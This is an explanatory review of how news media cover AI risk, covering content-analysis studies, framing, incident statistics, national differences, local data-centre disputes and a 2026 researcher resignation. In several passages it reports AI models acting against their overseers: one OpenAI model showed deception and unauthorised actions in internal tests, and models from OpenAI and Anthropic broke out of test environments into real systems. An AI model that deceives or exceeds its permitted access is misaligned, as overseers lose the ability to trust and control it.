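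Nguyen and Hekman also searched for terms related to four risks that come from the use of data. About 55 per cent of articles mentioned at least one. Bias and discrimination appeared in 931 articles, surveillance in 756, cybercrime or cyberwar in 621, and disinformation in 279. Stories about fundamental research and new technology mentioned these risks less often than stories about AI already in use. For example, 69 per cent of articles in the governance group mentioned bias, compared with 11 per cent in the technology development group. The search left out unemployment and loss of control, so readers cannot tell from the more critical tone they report whether newspapers had become more worried about either.

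*A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) lists this study among those that claim to find frames but produce a list of topics. This is a fair objection to calling the 14 groups frames. The label "A.I. & Healthcare", for example, names a subject but no cause, judgement or remedy, which Entman's definition would lead one to look for. The objection applies less to the counts of risk terms than to the labels.

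Graves-Sandriman also points to a larger study by Korneeva and colleagues, which found that the tone of British and American news became more positive between 1980 and 2020. Both trends could be real, since tone could have risen over the whole period and still dipped after 2015. The studies could also differ because they covered different outlets or used software that scores tone differently. The claim that coverage turned critical is best supported for a few liberal newspapers and technology sites in the second half of the 2010s. Even the American findings may not apply elsewhere, as *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news compared with the rest of the world.

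The best long series on the business press comes from Shen, who searched 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles for any that contained both an AI term and a word for risk or uncertainty. The share of articles with both rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. The search would count an article on a banking crisis that mentions a chatbot in passing, and when Shen read 20 articles from each of 18 recurring topics, four of the topics contained almost nothing about harm from AI. Such false matches probably make the 7.70 per cent figure too high, but they can't easily explain growth this large.

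Shen then used software to match the 14 remaining topics to seven categories of AI risk. It matched them to privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social, economic or environmental harm, but none to discrimination or failures of AI safety. The collection did include such articles, among them those with the extinction and Bing headlines, but the software didn't identify them as a separate topic. The labels can also be misleading, because on the days when "misinformation" news peaked, Shen found mostly articles about regulation, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act.

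### Caution, hype and disappointment

Critics have long accused journalists of hyping AI. Vicsek and colleagues tested this claim on 208 articles from three elite American daily newspapers. They included an article only if a newspaper database listed AI as a main subject and the headline or first paragraph discussed it. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article. Their reliability was generally above .80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

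The students measured tone by comparing the benefits and costs described in each article, including possible ones. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of articles and costs in 37 per cent. The students looked separately for hype, meaning grandiose expectations such as comparing AI to electricity or fire, and for disappointment, meaning claims that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. The *New York Times*, for example, expressed disappointment when it wrote of IBM's Watson that "the grand visions of the past are gone". Most articles contained neither. Disappointment was more common than hype, which tended to be confined to a sentence or two linked to someone in the industry.

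The coverage was cautious in that it avoided extravagant promises, but it still leaned towards benefits. Most of the caution was about whether AI worked. Technical shortcomings appeared in 53 per cent of the articles, concerns about power, regulation and oversight in 27 per cent, and bias or inequality in 25 per cent. Only five of the 208 articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Some articles treated slow progress as good news because it protected jobs. Someone who read all 208 would have learned to distrust sales claims but found little reason to fear losing control of AI.

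The tone varied sharply with the people whom reporters cited.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Developers and vendors may persuade some reporters to write favourable stories, but, as with former employees, part of the difference must come from the events being covered. Reporters can also be critical without quoting a critic. Of the single-sided articles, 21 per cent still stressed costs, and in these the journalists had added their own objections. The share was 38 per cent in the *New York Times* and 7 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*, though the groups were small.

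These findings conflict less than they seem to with the older charge that the press hypes AI. They cover July 2021 to June 2022, a lull in the three newspapers' coverage, which had peaked in 2019 and surged again only after the launch of ChatGPT. Brennen and colleagues studied 2018, when interest was climbing. They also looked at British outlets, while the three newspapers are American dailies that may be more critical than the rest of the press.

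The definition of hype matters even more, because Vicsek and colleagues call a period one of hype only if language is extravagant and attention is rising. A year in which coverage dipped could hardly meet the second condition, whatever the articles said. Their finding about language doesn't depend on that condition, so it is the stronger result. But Brennen and colleagues objected mainly to journalists uncritically accepting AI as a solution, which an article can do without extravagant language.

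The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit that reaches much the same conclusion. They examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, and found less hype than critics allege. Yet all three newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable and only its course as uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology. Whether they should have is a matter of editorial judgement, but either way, a newspaper can report every danger of AI and still leave out the option of not using it.

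Since ChatGPT, critics have worried about a different kind of exaggeration, which Vicsek and colleagues call "doomsday hype". It combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on catastrophe. Their own coding would not have captured this because it defined hype as positive. Even so, *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* finds that a business-focused "techno-capitalist" frame dominates coverage globally, with risk and ethics among the secondary themes.

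### Coding one article

The *Wall Street Journal* report that opened this discussion of frames, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, shows how coders turn an article into numbers and where they might disagree. The topics below come from Chuan and colleagues' codebook. The test of a source's stake and the tone scale come from Vicsek and colleagues.

| Feature | Code | Evidence in the article |
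|---|---|---|
| Main topic | Business and economy | OpenAI dropped a product planned for October |
| Other topics | Science and technology; threat | Internal tests found deception and unauthorised actions |
| Source | Company employee with a stake | Interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems |
| Frame | Loss of control; commercial delay | The model acted without permission; misbehaving agents "could stymie the industry's rapid progression" |
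| Tone | Mostly costs, some benefits | The model was more deceptive, but better at writing and difficult tasks |

The article's source is easy to code, but its main topic is harder. A second coder might well choose science and technology, because the test results take up much of Jain's account. The frame is harder still. If the codebook allows several frames, the article counts toward both loss of control and commercial stories. If it allows only one, the coder has to decide whether the *Journal* was mainly describing a dangerous machine or an industry behind schedule. A study with many such articles could report quite different results depending on which rule it uses.

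Coders who count harm need stricter instructions, because a frightening article can contain no harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, tells its coders to record only what the material says happened, not what it says could happen. They must support each label with the shortest exact quotation that states it, and write "unknown" where no quotation does. Under these rules, the slowdown of the industry doesn't count because it is only a forecast. The deception in testing did happen, but OpenAI never released the model, so the coder would have no injured member of the public to record.

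### More reports and more harm

Readers can easily miss that distinction when headlines announce a rise in AI incidents. The monitor that listed the Gragnano case collects news reports of incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which might. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media (such as deepfakes), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some took up a shrinking share, and others came and went.

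Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI incidents. After 2018, the number of reports on self-driving vehicles kept growing, but the number on robots fell significantly, and by 2019 journalists had turned to AI with broader effects on society. In its roundup for February to April 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described deepfake scams as still prominent and noted a pronounced cluster of incidents involving AI agents.

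A falling share of reports does not necessarily mean that a problem is shrinking, because the number of reports about it may still be rising. If privacy accounted for 40 of 200 reports one year and 60 of 600 the next, its share would halve from 20 to 10 per cent, while the number of privacy reports would rise by half. The OECD says on its monitor that AI incidents as a whole seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news.

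Raw counts of AI incidents can overstate how much more dangerous AI has become. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and presents the rise as an acceleration of documented harm. But *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that such counts depend on how widely people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how much the media cover those harms. These factors roughly multiply. If use doubled over the two years and the share of harms that reporters cover rose by a fifth, the count would grow 2.4-fold, as it did, without AI becoming any more dangerous per use, although total harm would still have doubled.

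*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate changes in danger from changes in use and public attention. For self-driving cars, it divides incidents by the autonomous miles that companies report to California's vehicle regulator. It uses Google search trends to estimate when public attention, rather than danger, has increased reporting. The method works best where somebody records use. Nobody counts deepfakes, so the paper uses a much weaker measure, the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub.

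Most incidents also never reach the AI Incident Database, because journalists cover only some of them, as TIME noted, and only some of that coverage is added. *The Watchtower Imperative* is right that the totals are far too low, but that doesn't mean their growth is understated too. If reporters used to miss 95 per cent of incidents and now miss 90 per cent, the total would have doubled through better reporting alone, while remaining far too low.

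### AI as a contest between elites

In *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, published on the left-wing American news site Truthout, Roth (2026) argues that stories about races between companies or countries neglect the people affected and turn the public into bystanders who can only adopt AI or get left behind. The main example is the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Reporters said the case would "shape the future", but Roth says they never covered whose future was at stake. Roth favors the journalism professor Jay Rosen's rule that reporting should give "not the odds, but the stakes".

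The criticism fits some headlines well. "Two-horse race" invites readers to ask who will win, and those with no shares in either company have little reason to care. However, Roth argues from examples and does not count stories. Existing counts suggest that race stories are only part of the coverage. Chuan and colleagues found that 48 per cent of articles concentrated on effects on society rather than on individuals, and Lee and Park found that societal effects were among the most frequent subjects in two elite newspapers. Neither study separated stories about corporate rivalry from the rest, so Roth may still be right about those.

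Editors can also reasonably answer that ownership and control of AI are public matters. OpenAI began in 2015 with a promise to benefit all of humanity, and in October 2025 it announced a new for-profit subsidiary. Whether investors, a charity's board or a court can hold it to that promise affects many people who will never buy its shares. Rivalry can also cause risk. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, published in the *Financial Times*, Murgia (2026) argued that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic had produced a race towards ever more powerful models. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggested that without their rivalry the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly. A reporter who ignored the rivalry would leave out part of the reason companies take risks.

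This defence applies to stories that connect the contest to its consequences, not to a trial report that describes only Musk's testimony and Altman's reaction. To satisfy Rosen's rule, the reporter would have to add a few sentences on what OpenAI could do under one verdict but not the other, and who outside the courtroom would notice the difference.

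## How coverage differs between countries and localities

American and British newspapers supplied most of the articles in the studies above, so people elsewhere may read about different risks. In *The Many Morals of AI*, published in October 2026, Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman of McGill University compared English-language news from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The articles date from January 2022 to early September 2024 and come from 12 outlets, including the *Wall Street Journal*, *China Daily*, the *Times of India* and Al Jazeera English.

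### The moral of the story

A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, many of which mentioned AI only in passing or were about Air India. GPT-4o listed three central topics for each article, and the researchers kept the 8,924 that had AI as one of the three. For comparison, they added 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region, so the study's total of 12,924 includes 4,000 articles that are not mainly about AI.

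Next, they asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to give the moral of each story in one sentence and reduce it to at most three keywords. A report on a hospital that withdrew a faulty diagnostic tool might yield "Test new technology before trusting it with patients", and then "prudence" and "safety". Small changes in a prompt can alter a model's answer, so the researchers wrote eight versions of the prompt and picked one at random for each article. They classed 13 keywords as cautionary, including risk, fairness and accountability, and 10 as signs of an innovation story, including growth, efficiency and opportunity, and a story could be both or neither.

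North American stories more often had morals about scepticism, exploitation and greed, while stories from the other regions leaned towards prosperity, competitiveness and cooperation. Overall, a North American article about AI was 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral.

Piper and Pearman favour the explanation that North American journalists are negative about most things, rather than unusually worried about AI. They estimated a 33 per cent chance that a North American article about AI was negative, compared with 13 to 15 per cent in the other regions. For the comparison articles, the North American figure was higher, at 41 per cent. When they adjusted for sentiment, the gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0. The adjusted gap stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn.

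That adjustment probably removes too much. The sentiment prompts in the study's appendix are about how a story portrays AI, not how gloomy the story is. An article that warns readers about AI will usually portray it negatively, so adjusting for sentiment also shrinks any difference in warnings, whatever its cause. The comparison articles also don't represent ordinary news well, since all of them matched a search for AI. The study is therefore better evidence of the greater caution in North American coverage than of the reason for it.

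The keywords are imperfect too. Human raters judged 96 per cent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 per cent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' lists of the most common keywords matched only loosely. "Trust" and "security" count as cautionary, so a story in which a bank says customers trust its secure chatbot could be misclassified.

A more serious limit is that every article was in English. The state-owned *China Daily* is written largely for foreigners, and most people in China read the news in Chinese. India's English-language newspapers reach a better-educated minority, and many readers of the Gulf's English-language press are expatriates. The study therefore cannot show what most people in Chengdu or Cairo read about AI, or whether news in Hindi is as positive as the *Times of India*.

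### Which risks come first

Allaham and colleagues looked more narrowly at the kinds of AI harm that newspapers report. Of their 31,252 articles, 12,385 described at least one negative effect. GPT-4o sorted these effects into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of four categories. An article can count towards more than one category.

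| Country | Articles | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Safety failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37% | 31% | 20% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 37% | 38% | 21% | 19% |
| India | 1,255 | 29% | 35% | 16% | 15% |
| Australia | 561 | 35% | 39% | 20% | 14% |
| Israel | 266 | 25% | 35% | 26% | 21% |
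| South Africa | 206 | 45% | 33% | 24% | 18% |

Outlets in the United States and South Africa covered social, economic and environmental harm most, a broad category that includes job losses, inequality, concentrated power, weak regulation and the energy that data centres use. Outlets in the other four countries gave the most coverage to malicious use, which includes disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud, though the two categories were nearly tied in Britain, only 25 articles apart. Discrimination and toxic content ranked second in Israel, and the researchers suggest that the region's conflicts may have drawn attention to how AI systems misrepresent people or moderate what they post.

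Safety failures ranked lower in every country. The figures for this category overstate coverage of AI systems escaping control, because they also include ordinary unreliability, such as a chatbot giving wrong answers. Risks from relying too much on AI or handing it too many decisions received the least attention, at about 9 per cent of all articles.

Some of the national samples come from very few newsrooms. The *Daily Maverick* supplied 72 per cent of the South African articles, and the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71 per cent of the Israeli ones. Two websites supplied three-quarters of the Indian sample. The South African articles' emphasis on inequality could plausibly reflect how unequal the country is, but it could also reflect the interests of a few editors at one publication.

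### Left, right and business in the United States

The American sample was large enough for Allaham and colleagues to divide by politics, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places outlets on a left-right scale. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of articles from right-wing outlets and 25 per cent of those from left-wing ones. Malicious use also appeared more often in right-wing outlets (43 per cent, compared with 36 per cent), while social, economic and environmental harm appeared more often in left-wing ones (37 per cent, compared with 26 per cent).

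A count of risk categories alone would make right-wing and left-wing outlets look more alike than they are. Right-wing outlets wrote more about discrimination, but they often meant discrimination against conservatives. They complained that Google's Gemini drew America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's training data might skew its answers against conservatives. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because facial recognition software had matched her to a carjacking suspect. On malicious use, right-wing outlets feared that the government would "make AI woke" and use it to suppress conservative opinion, while left-wing outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories.

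Left-wing and right-wing outlets also described safety differently. Left-wing outlets concentrated on systems that did not work properly, such as ChatGPT guardrails that users could easily break. Right-wing outlets wrote more about AI that was too powerful, including the possibility of it wiping out humanity. This does not fit the common assumption that existential risk is a liberal worry. However, the researchers gave examples of the contrast and did not count how often it appeared.

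Outlets rated slightly right of centre wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm, at 40 per cent. More than nine in ten articles in that group came from *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business. The result therefore probably has more to do with business journalism, which covers jobs, competition and regulation every day, than with moderate conservatism. Business media can be more favourable to AI overall and still report its economic harms more often than other outlets.

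The right-wing group, by contrast, was small, and three conservative websites, Hot Air, NewsBusters and the Daily Caller, supplied about three-quarters of it. Fox News reaches a much larger audience. *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech* (Hansen, 2026) analysed how the network has discussed AI risk since ChatGPT's release and identified three main themes: a Chinese threat to the nation, ideological overreach by "the Left", and individual responsibility.

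Each theme makes some remedies look sensible and others suspect. If the danger is China, slowing American companies down seems reckless. If it is left-wing censorship, a government agency that checks AI models looks like part of the problem. If individuals are responsible for protecting themselves, regulating the company seems unnecessary. By contrast, the two elite newspapers that Lee and Park studied more often looked to society for remedies.

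Hansen calls the combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism. The label is an interpretation, and Hansen openly takes a political position in favour of AI for "human flourishing". The themes have more support than the label, because the conservative websites in the other study also complained about leftist control of AI. Neither study shows that viewers adopted these views, and people who already held them may have chosen Fox for that reason. Politics may divide the press even more in Europe, where Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos found the largest differences between political leanings of the six world regions they compared in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025).

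### Four explanations

Researchers and critics suggest that state control of the press, local industry, national strategy, and the economics of publishing may explain the national differences. Each explanation fits some countries but not others.

State control of the press may make coverage more optimistic in China, but it is a poor predictor of how the four regions rank on cautionary coverage. After adjustment for sentiment, the odds that an article had a cautionary moral were about 35 per cent lower in the Chinese outlets than in the North American ones, but they were also 21 per cent lower in the outlets from India, where newspapers are mostly private. The odds in the Middle Eastern outlets were almost the same as in North America, although these outlets came from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, neither of which has a free press.

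Taiwan is a harder case for that explanation, because its press is free and competitive. For the master's thesis *When ChatGPT Took Center Stage*, Kung (2026) analysed 988 articles on generative AI from four Taiwanese outlets, including the business newspaper *Economic Daily News*. Kung found that the coverage reported risks, including false information and lost jobs, but combined optimism about technology with national pride. Journalists often linked AI to Taiwan's place in the semiconductor supply chain, and to its industrial advantages, competitiveness and development.

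This fits the local industry explanation, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and earns money whichever AI company succeeds. The United States fits less well, because its newspapers were among the most cautious in Piper and Pearman's study even though it is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The kind of industry may matter more than its size. Even in North America, articles that involved semiconductors were more positive about AI than those that involved politics, law or entertainment. One possible reason is that chip orders benefit the towns where chips are made, while chatbots could compete with the journalists who write about them.

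The Taiwanese example cannot separate the influence of local industry on coverage from that of national strategy, because Taiwan's government also treats chips as essential to the island's security. Fox News is a better test. It presents AI as a contest with China, although no American government can order it to, and many other American outlets give the contest less prominence. So a national rivalry gives journalists a ready-made frame, but editors in a free press can choose not to use it.

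Commercial pressure alone can't explain why Indian newspapers were less than half as likely as North American news to be negative about AI. Alarming headlines may bring in more readers, which could encourage negative coverage, but Indian newspapers also compete for readers.

Bárbara Mota has proposed another cause in a study of 6,829 articles from 12 major newspapers, half from richer countries of the "Global North" and half from the Global South (summarised in Freie Universität Berlin, 2026). Mota argues that the two groups cover AI differently because they are at different stages of adopting it. This could help explain India's optimism. However, adoption, income, political system and press tradition vary together across countries, and no sample of 12 newspapers can separate their effects.

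### The same data centre as good news and bad

Some of these pressures are easier to see in a single town. When a company opens an office or a research hub, local business reporters usually write about investment and jobs, and there may be little else to report, since office work rarely disturbs the neighbours. A data centre, which houses computers that train and run AI models, also needs land, a lot of electricity and often water. Some places are keen to have one anyway. Sara Sanchez, who writes for the business newspaper El Paso Inc., told the Columbia Journalism Review that El Paso, Texas, has long been looking for its "next big economic driver".

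On 18 August 2025 Applied Digital, a Texas company that builds data centres, announced one for Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 900 people near Fargo. The local radio station KFGO carried a report from the news site North Dakota Monitor, based mainly on information from the company. The project would cost $3 billion, employ more than 200 people full-time and have a capacity of 280 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 200,000 American homes.

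A week later, the same newsroom ran a story with a very different headline, *Data Center Proposed for Harwood Prompts Anger* (Dubensky, 2025). It described residents lining up to question the company and the local electricity cooperative about noise, water, jobs and utility bills. Some also worried about the project's effect on the town's character. The plans hadn't changed between the two stories, but the first was based on a company announcement and the second on a public meeting, where reporters could hear from people who would live next to the building.

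Some of those people had mixed views. KFGO estimated that 300 people attended a meeting at the community centre and quoted Mark Kerkvliet, a resident for 38 years. He thought the project was "great" and accepted the company's account of its water-saving cooling system, but worried about how its power use would affect the cost of living in Harwood. In Route Fifty's *Controversial data center moves forward in eastern North Dakota* (2025), another resident, Darlene Meyer, had come to accept the project partly because Fargo was trying to annex the land. MPR News' *Proposed AI data center sparks debate near Fargo* (2025) gave the company's figures for jobs and investment beneath a photograph of a man with a sign that read "Water for farms, not for AI."

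The investment figure can mislead readers about what a town gains. If Applied Digital's $3 billion project creates 200 jobs, the company will have spent $15 million on each. At the promised average salary of $64,000, those jobs would pay about $12.8 million a year in total, well under 1 per cent of the figure in the headlines. Tax revenue may matter more. In OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026), Chris Clark, head of the Georgia Chamber of Commerce, presented data centres' small workforce as an advantage because it doesn't strain housing or schools. He said one huge data centre under construction nearby would generate more property tax value than all the county's residents combined. A reporter can check claims like these against the tax agreement, if the town has published it.

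Local officials often sign nondisclosure agreements that keep data centre projects from the public. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the mayors of Harwood and Fargo signed such agreements with Applied Digital in July 2025, weeks before the public heard of the project. In Virginia, researchers found that local governments had signed them for at least 25 of the 31 data centres studied, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The economics of publishing matter most in these cases, because a newspaper with several reporters at city hall might discover a secret project, while a town with no reporters will probably first hear about it from the company, when it suits the company.

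Once a project is public, local government gives reporters many chances to cover opposition to it. OK Energy Today's *Findings of a data center study* (2026) reported that data centres were discussed in nearly 10 per cent of local government meetings by spring 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in early 2023. Haughey (2026), in *2026 Data Center Report Analyzes New Challenges Shaping Industry Narratives*, wrote that local coverage was outpacing national coverage and that the media were largely sceptical. Haughey was writing for INK, a public relations agency that advises technology and energy companies and has an interest in telling potential clients that they need help, but the rise in local government discussion makes its finding believable.

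### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states voted on local ballot measures about data centres. In *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, Trapnell (2026) counted 41 measures for *Newsweek*, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. The election reference site Ballotpedia found that voters backed limits or expressed opposition in 40 of them. Some measures banned data centres outright or above a certain size, three in Maine stopped them for six months, and others changed zoning rules or only recorded residents' opinion.

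No official list defines a data-centre measure, so the totals vary. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quoted CNBC's count, also 41. Rogelberg used a consultancy's figure of 45, with one exception. The political scientist Jason Miklian gave 42 with no exceptions, and wrote in *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (2026) that voters had rejected all the data-centre proposals on the ballot. The totals lead to the same broad conclusion, but they produce different headlines depending on whether voters are reported to have rejected every measure or all but one.

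Outlets also differed in whom they focused on when reporting the result. CNBC treated technology companies as the injured party, writing that the data-centre boom had "hit a roadblock" that further complicated the industry's expansion plans. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) reported for Fox Business on voters' concerns about electricity costs and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, written for Capital B, a news site about Black communities, Mahoney (2026) added pollution and the years that Black environmental organisers had already spent on the issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gave prominence to candidates who had campaigned against tax breaks for data centres.

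Betz's even-handed article complicates an earlier accusation by the liberal watchdog Media Matters against the same company. *Fox Business is framing local data center opposition as a threat* argued that the channel had increasingly portrayed opponents as harming America's ability to compete with China, or even as aligned with foreign influence. Its examples come from television programmes such as Stuart Varney's, where hosts give their opinions, while Betz was writing a news story for the website. The accusation could be accurate about the television programmes even though Betz's article is even-handed, so someone who watches the channel might get a different picture from someone who only reads the site.

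All this coverage of AI is mainly about data centres. Voters who followed it closely would have learned about power grids, water and tax law, but almost nothing about deceptive models or cyberattacks. A vote against a data centre is therefore poor evidence of what people think about the risks that researchers at frontier developers study.

### The town that was said to favour data centres

Harwood was Ballotpedia's one exception, and the national headlines about it were misleading. Headlines in *Fortune*, Bloomberg and *Newsweek* (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*) all said the town had voted "in favor". Residents had voted 325 to 105 against a charter amendment that would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the town approved any large industrial project. The amendment would not have affected the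 data centre already under construction.

Two months earlier, KFGO's *Proposed Harwood charter amendment looking to make industrial negotiations more transparent* (2026) had presented the same amendment as a matter of openness. Someone could reasonably support data centres and vote for it, or oppose them and vote against it because of the cost. Mayor Blake Hankey argued that the requirements would have financially burdened such a small town and could have affected other businesses. Greenwood and Rogelberg both explained what the amendment did, so anyone who read past the headline could correct the impression it gave.

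The outlets also chose different sources. Rogelberg quoted Michael Swartz, the software developer who led the campaign for the amendment, and his wife Amanda. He also quoted Nick Phillips of Applied Digital, who described town halls and one-on-one meetings that went "well above and beyond" the legal requirements. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) returned to the story two weeks after the election, with Swartz and Matt Gardner, director of the state's League of Cities, as sources. Swartz blamed a rewritten ballot summary that made the amendment sound more burdensome. The regional chamber of commerce had also joined some residents in paying for mailers against it. Gardner saw the result as local democracy working.

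### What is known about the influence on residents

Nobody has shown that news coverage caused these results, and the town vote tallies don't show what voters had read. Measuring the coverage's influence would require interviewing the same residents repeatedly or running an experiment with local outlets, like the one by King, Schneer and White.

Many other causes are plausible. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres a central theme of a successful Senate campaign. An October poll by Bowling Green State University found that 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new ones, so opposition extended well beyond the towns that voted. The state already has more than 200 data centres, and some residents can hear them.

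People notice a higher electricity bill, like other problems they experience directly, without news coverage. But the bill doesn't show why it went up. Residents have to learn from a neighbour, a politician or a reporter that a data centre might be responsible, so coverage may influence whom they blame more than whether they are worried.

In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), researchers used software to group about 240 Reddit posts that opposed data centres. The largest group, 43 per cent, was about electricity and water, and the next, 34 per cent, was about secrecy and community resistance. One person had read articles about the "influx of jobs" but still believed that residents would end up paying much of the cost of running the data centre. Reddit users are not typical voters, however, and a single post can't show how common this reaction is.

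News coverage may matter more for when residents learn about a project than for what it persuades them to think. Miklian compared 2,191 data-centre projects with local policy records and found that communities that successfully resisted were most likely to have adopted their first restriction within six months of the announcement. This is probably partly because towns with strong opposition both act sooner and win more often. Still, residents cannot organise against a project they haven't heard of. Harwood's council approved Applied Digital's plans the month after the company announced them, and the amendment did not reach voters until 14 months later.

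## How AI risk became a leading news story in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the AI industry. Within eight days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for slower development, a senator had promised a bill to pause it, and Politico had published a poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. The episode is a useful test of agenda-setting because it has a clear starting date and pollsters had already asked some of the relevant questions.

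### From a post on X to the business press

Reporters had reason to take such a warning seriously. Over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. The Associated Press (AP) mentioned these incidents in its first story on Coxon, which MPR News published on 9 September as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

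Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The AP reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, including repeat views by the same person, so the audience was probably smaller.

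By the next morning, the technology site The Next Web had published Stanciuc's (2026) *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, which gave the fullest account of Coxon's argument. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop, and he argued that private companies should not be making that decision alone.

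Stanciuc also reported a reply from Evan Hubinger that made the resignation harder to dismiss. Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Stanciuc paraphrased this more harshly, writing that the company "is not on a path to finding one". A reader could take that to mean Anthropic was failing, when Hubinger had said only that it was not clearly on track.

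The AP's first version quoted Coxon only from his posts, because he did not answer its messages. Neither company replied immediately, so the AP gave Anthropic's side from a recent statement that the company was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The AP added context about the summer's incidents, both companies' plans to sell shares to the public, and their competition with each other and with China. *Fortune* published a fuller version the next morning as *Gambling with our lives* (2026). It reported that Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, had called that week for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. It also mentioned that two current Anthropic employees had agreed with Coxon, but didn't name them, give Hubinger's estimate, or mention that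 one of them ran the relevant research.

*Fortune* said in its headline that Coxon had quit "in alarm at what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but according to the article, he spent those three years at two companies. The headline also makes him sound like a witness to hidden wrongdoing, whereas the posts the AP quoted were mostly about where the technology was heading.

Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict a story like this if company insiders now play the role that officials played in his account. Sanders and others had called for safeguards before, and both companies had already lost prominent staff over safety. This time a serving head of research agreed in public, soon after the companies had reported models getting out. It is impossible to say whether the public agreement or the companies' reports mattered more to editors.

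Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then published a long essay asking the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and the *New York Times* covered it on 12 September. Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the essay, as Landymore (2026) reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the technology site Futurism. From then on, reporters no longer needed Coxon, who wasn't talking to them, because they had three of the best-known people in the industry on the record and a president who disagreed.

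### How polls became part of the story

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity "almost certain", 20 per cent "significant" and 26 per cent moderate, a total of 63 per cent. Landymore reports that another 22 per cent thought the risk very small or nonexistent.

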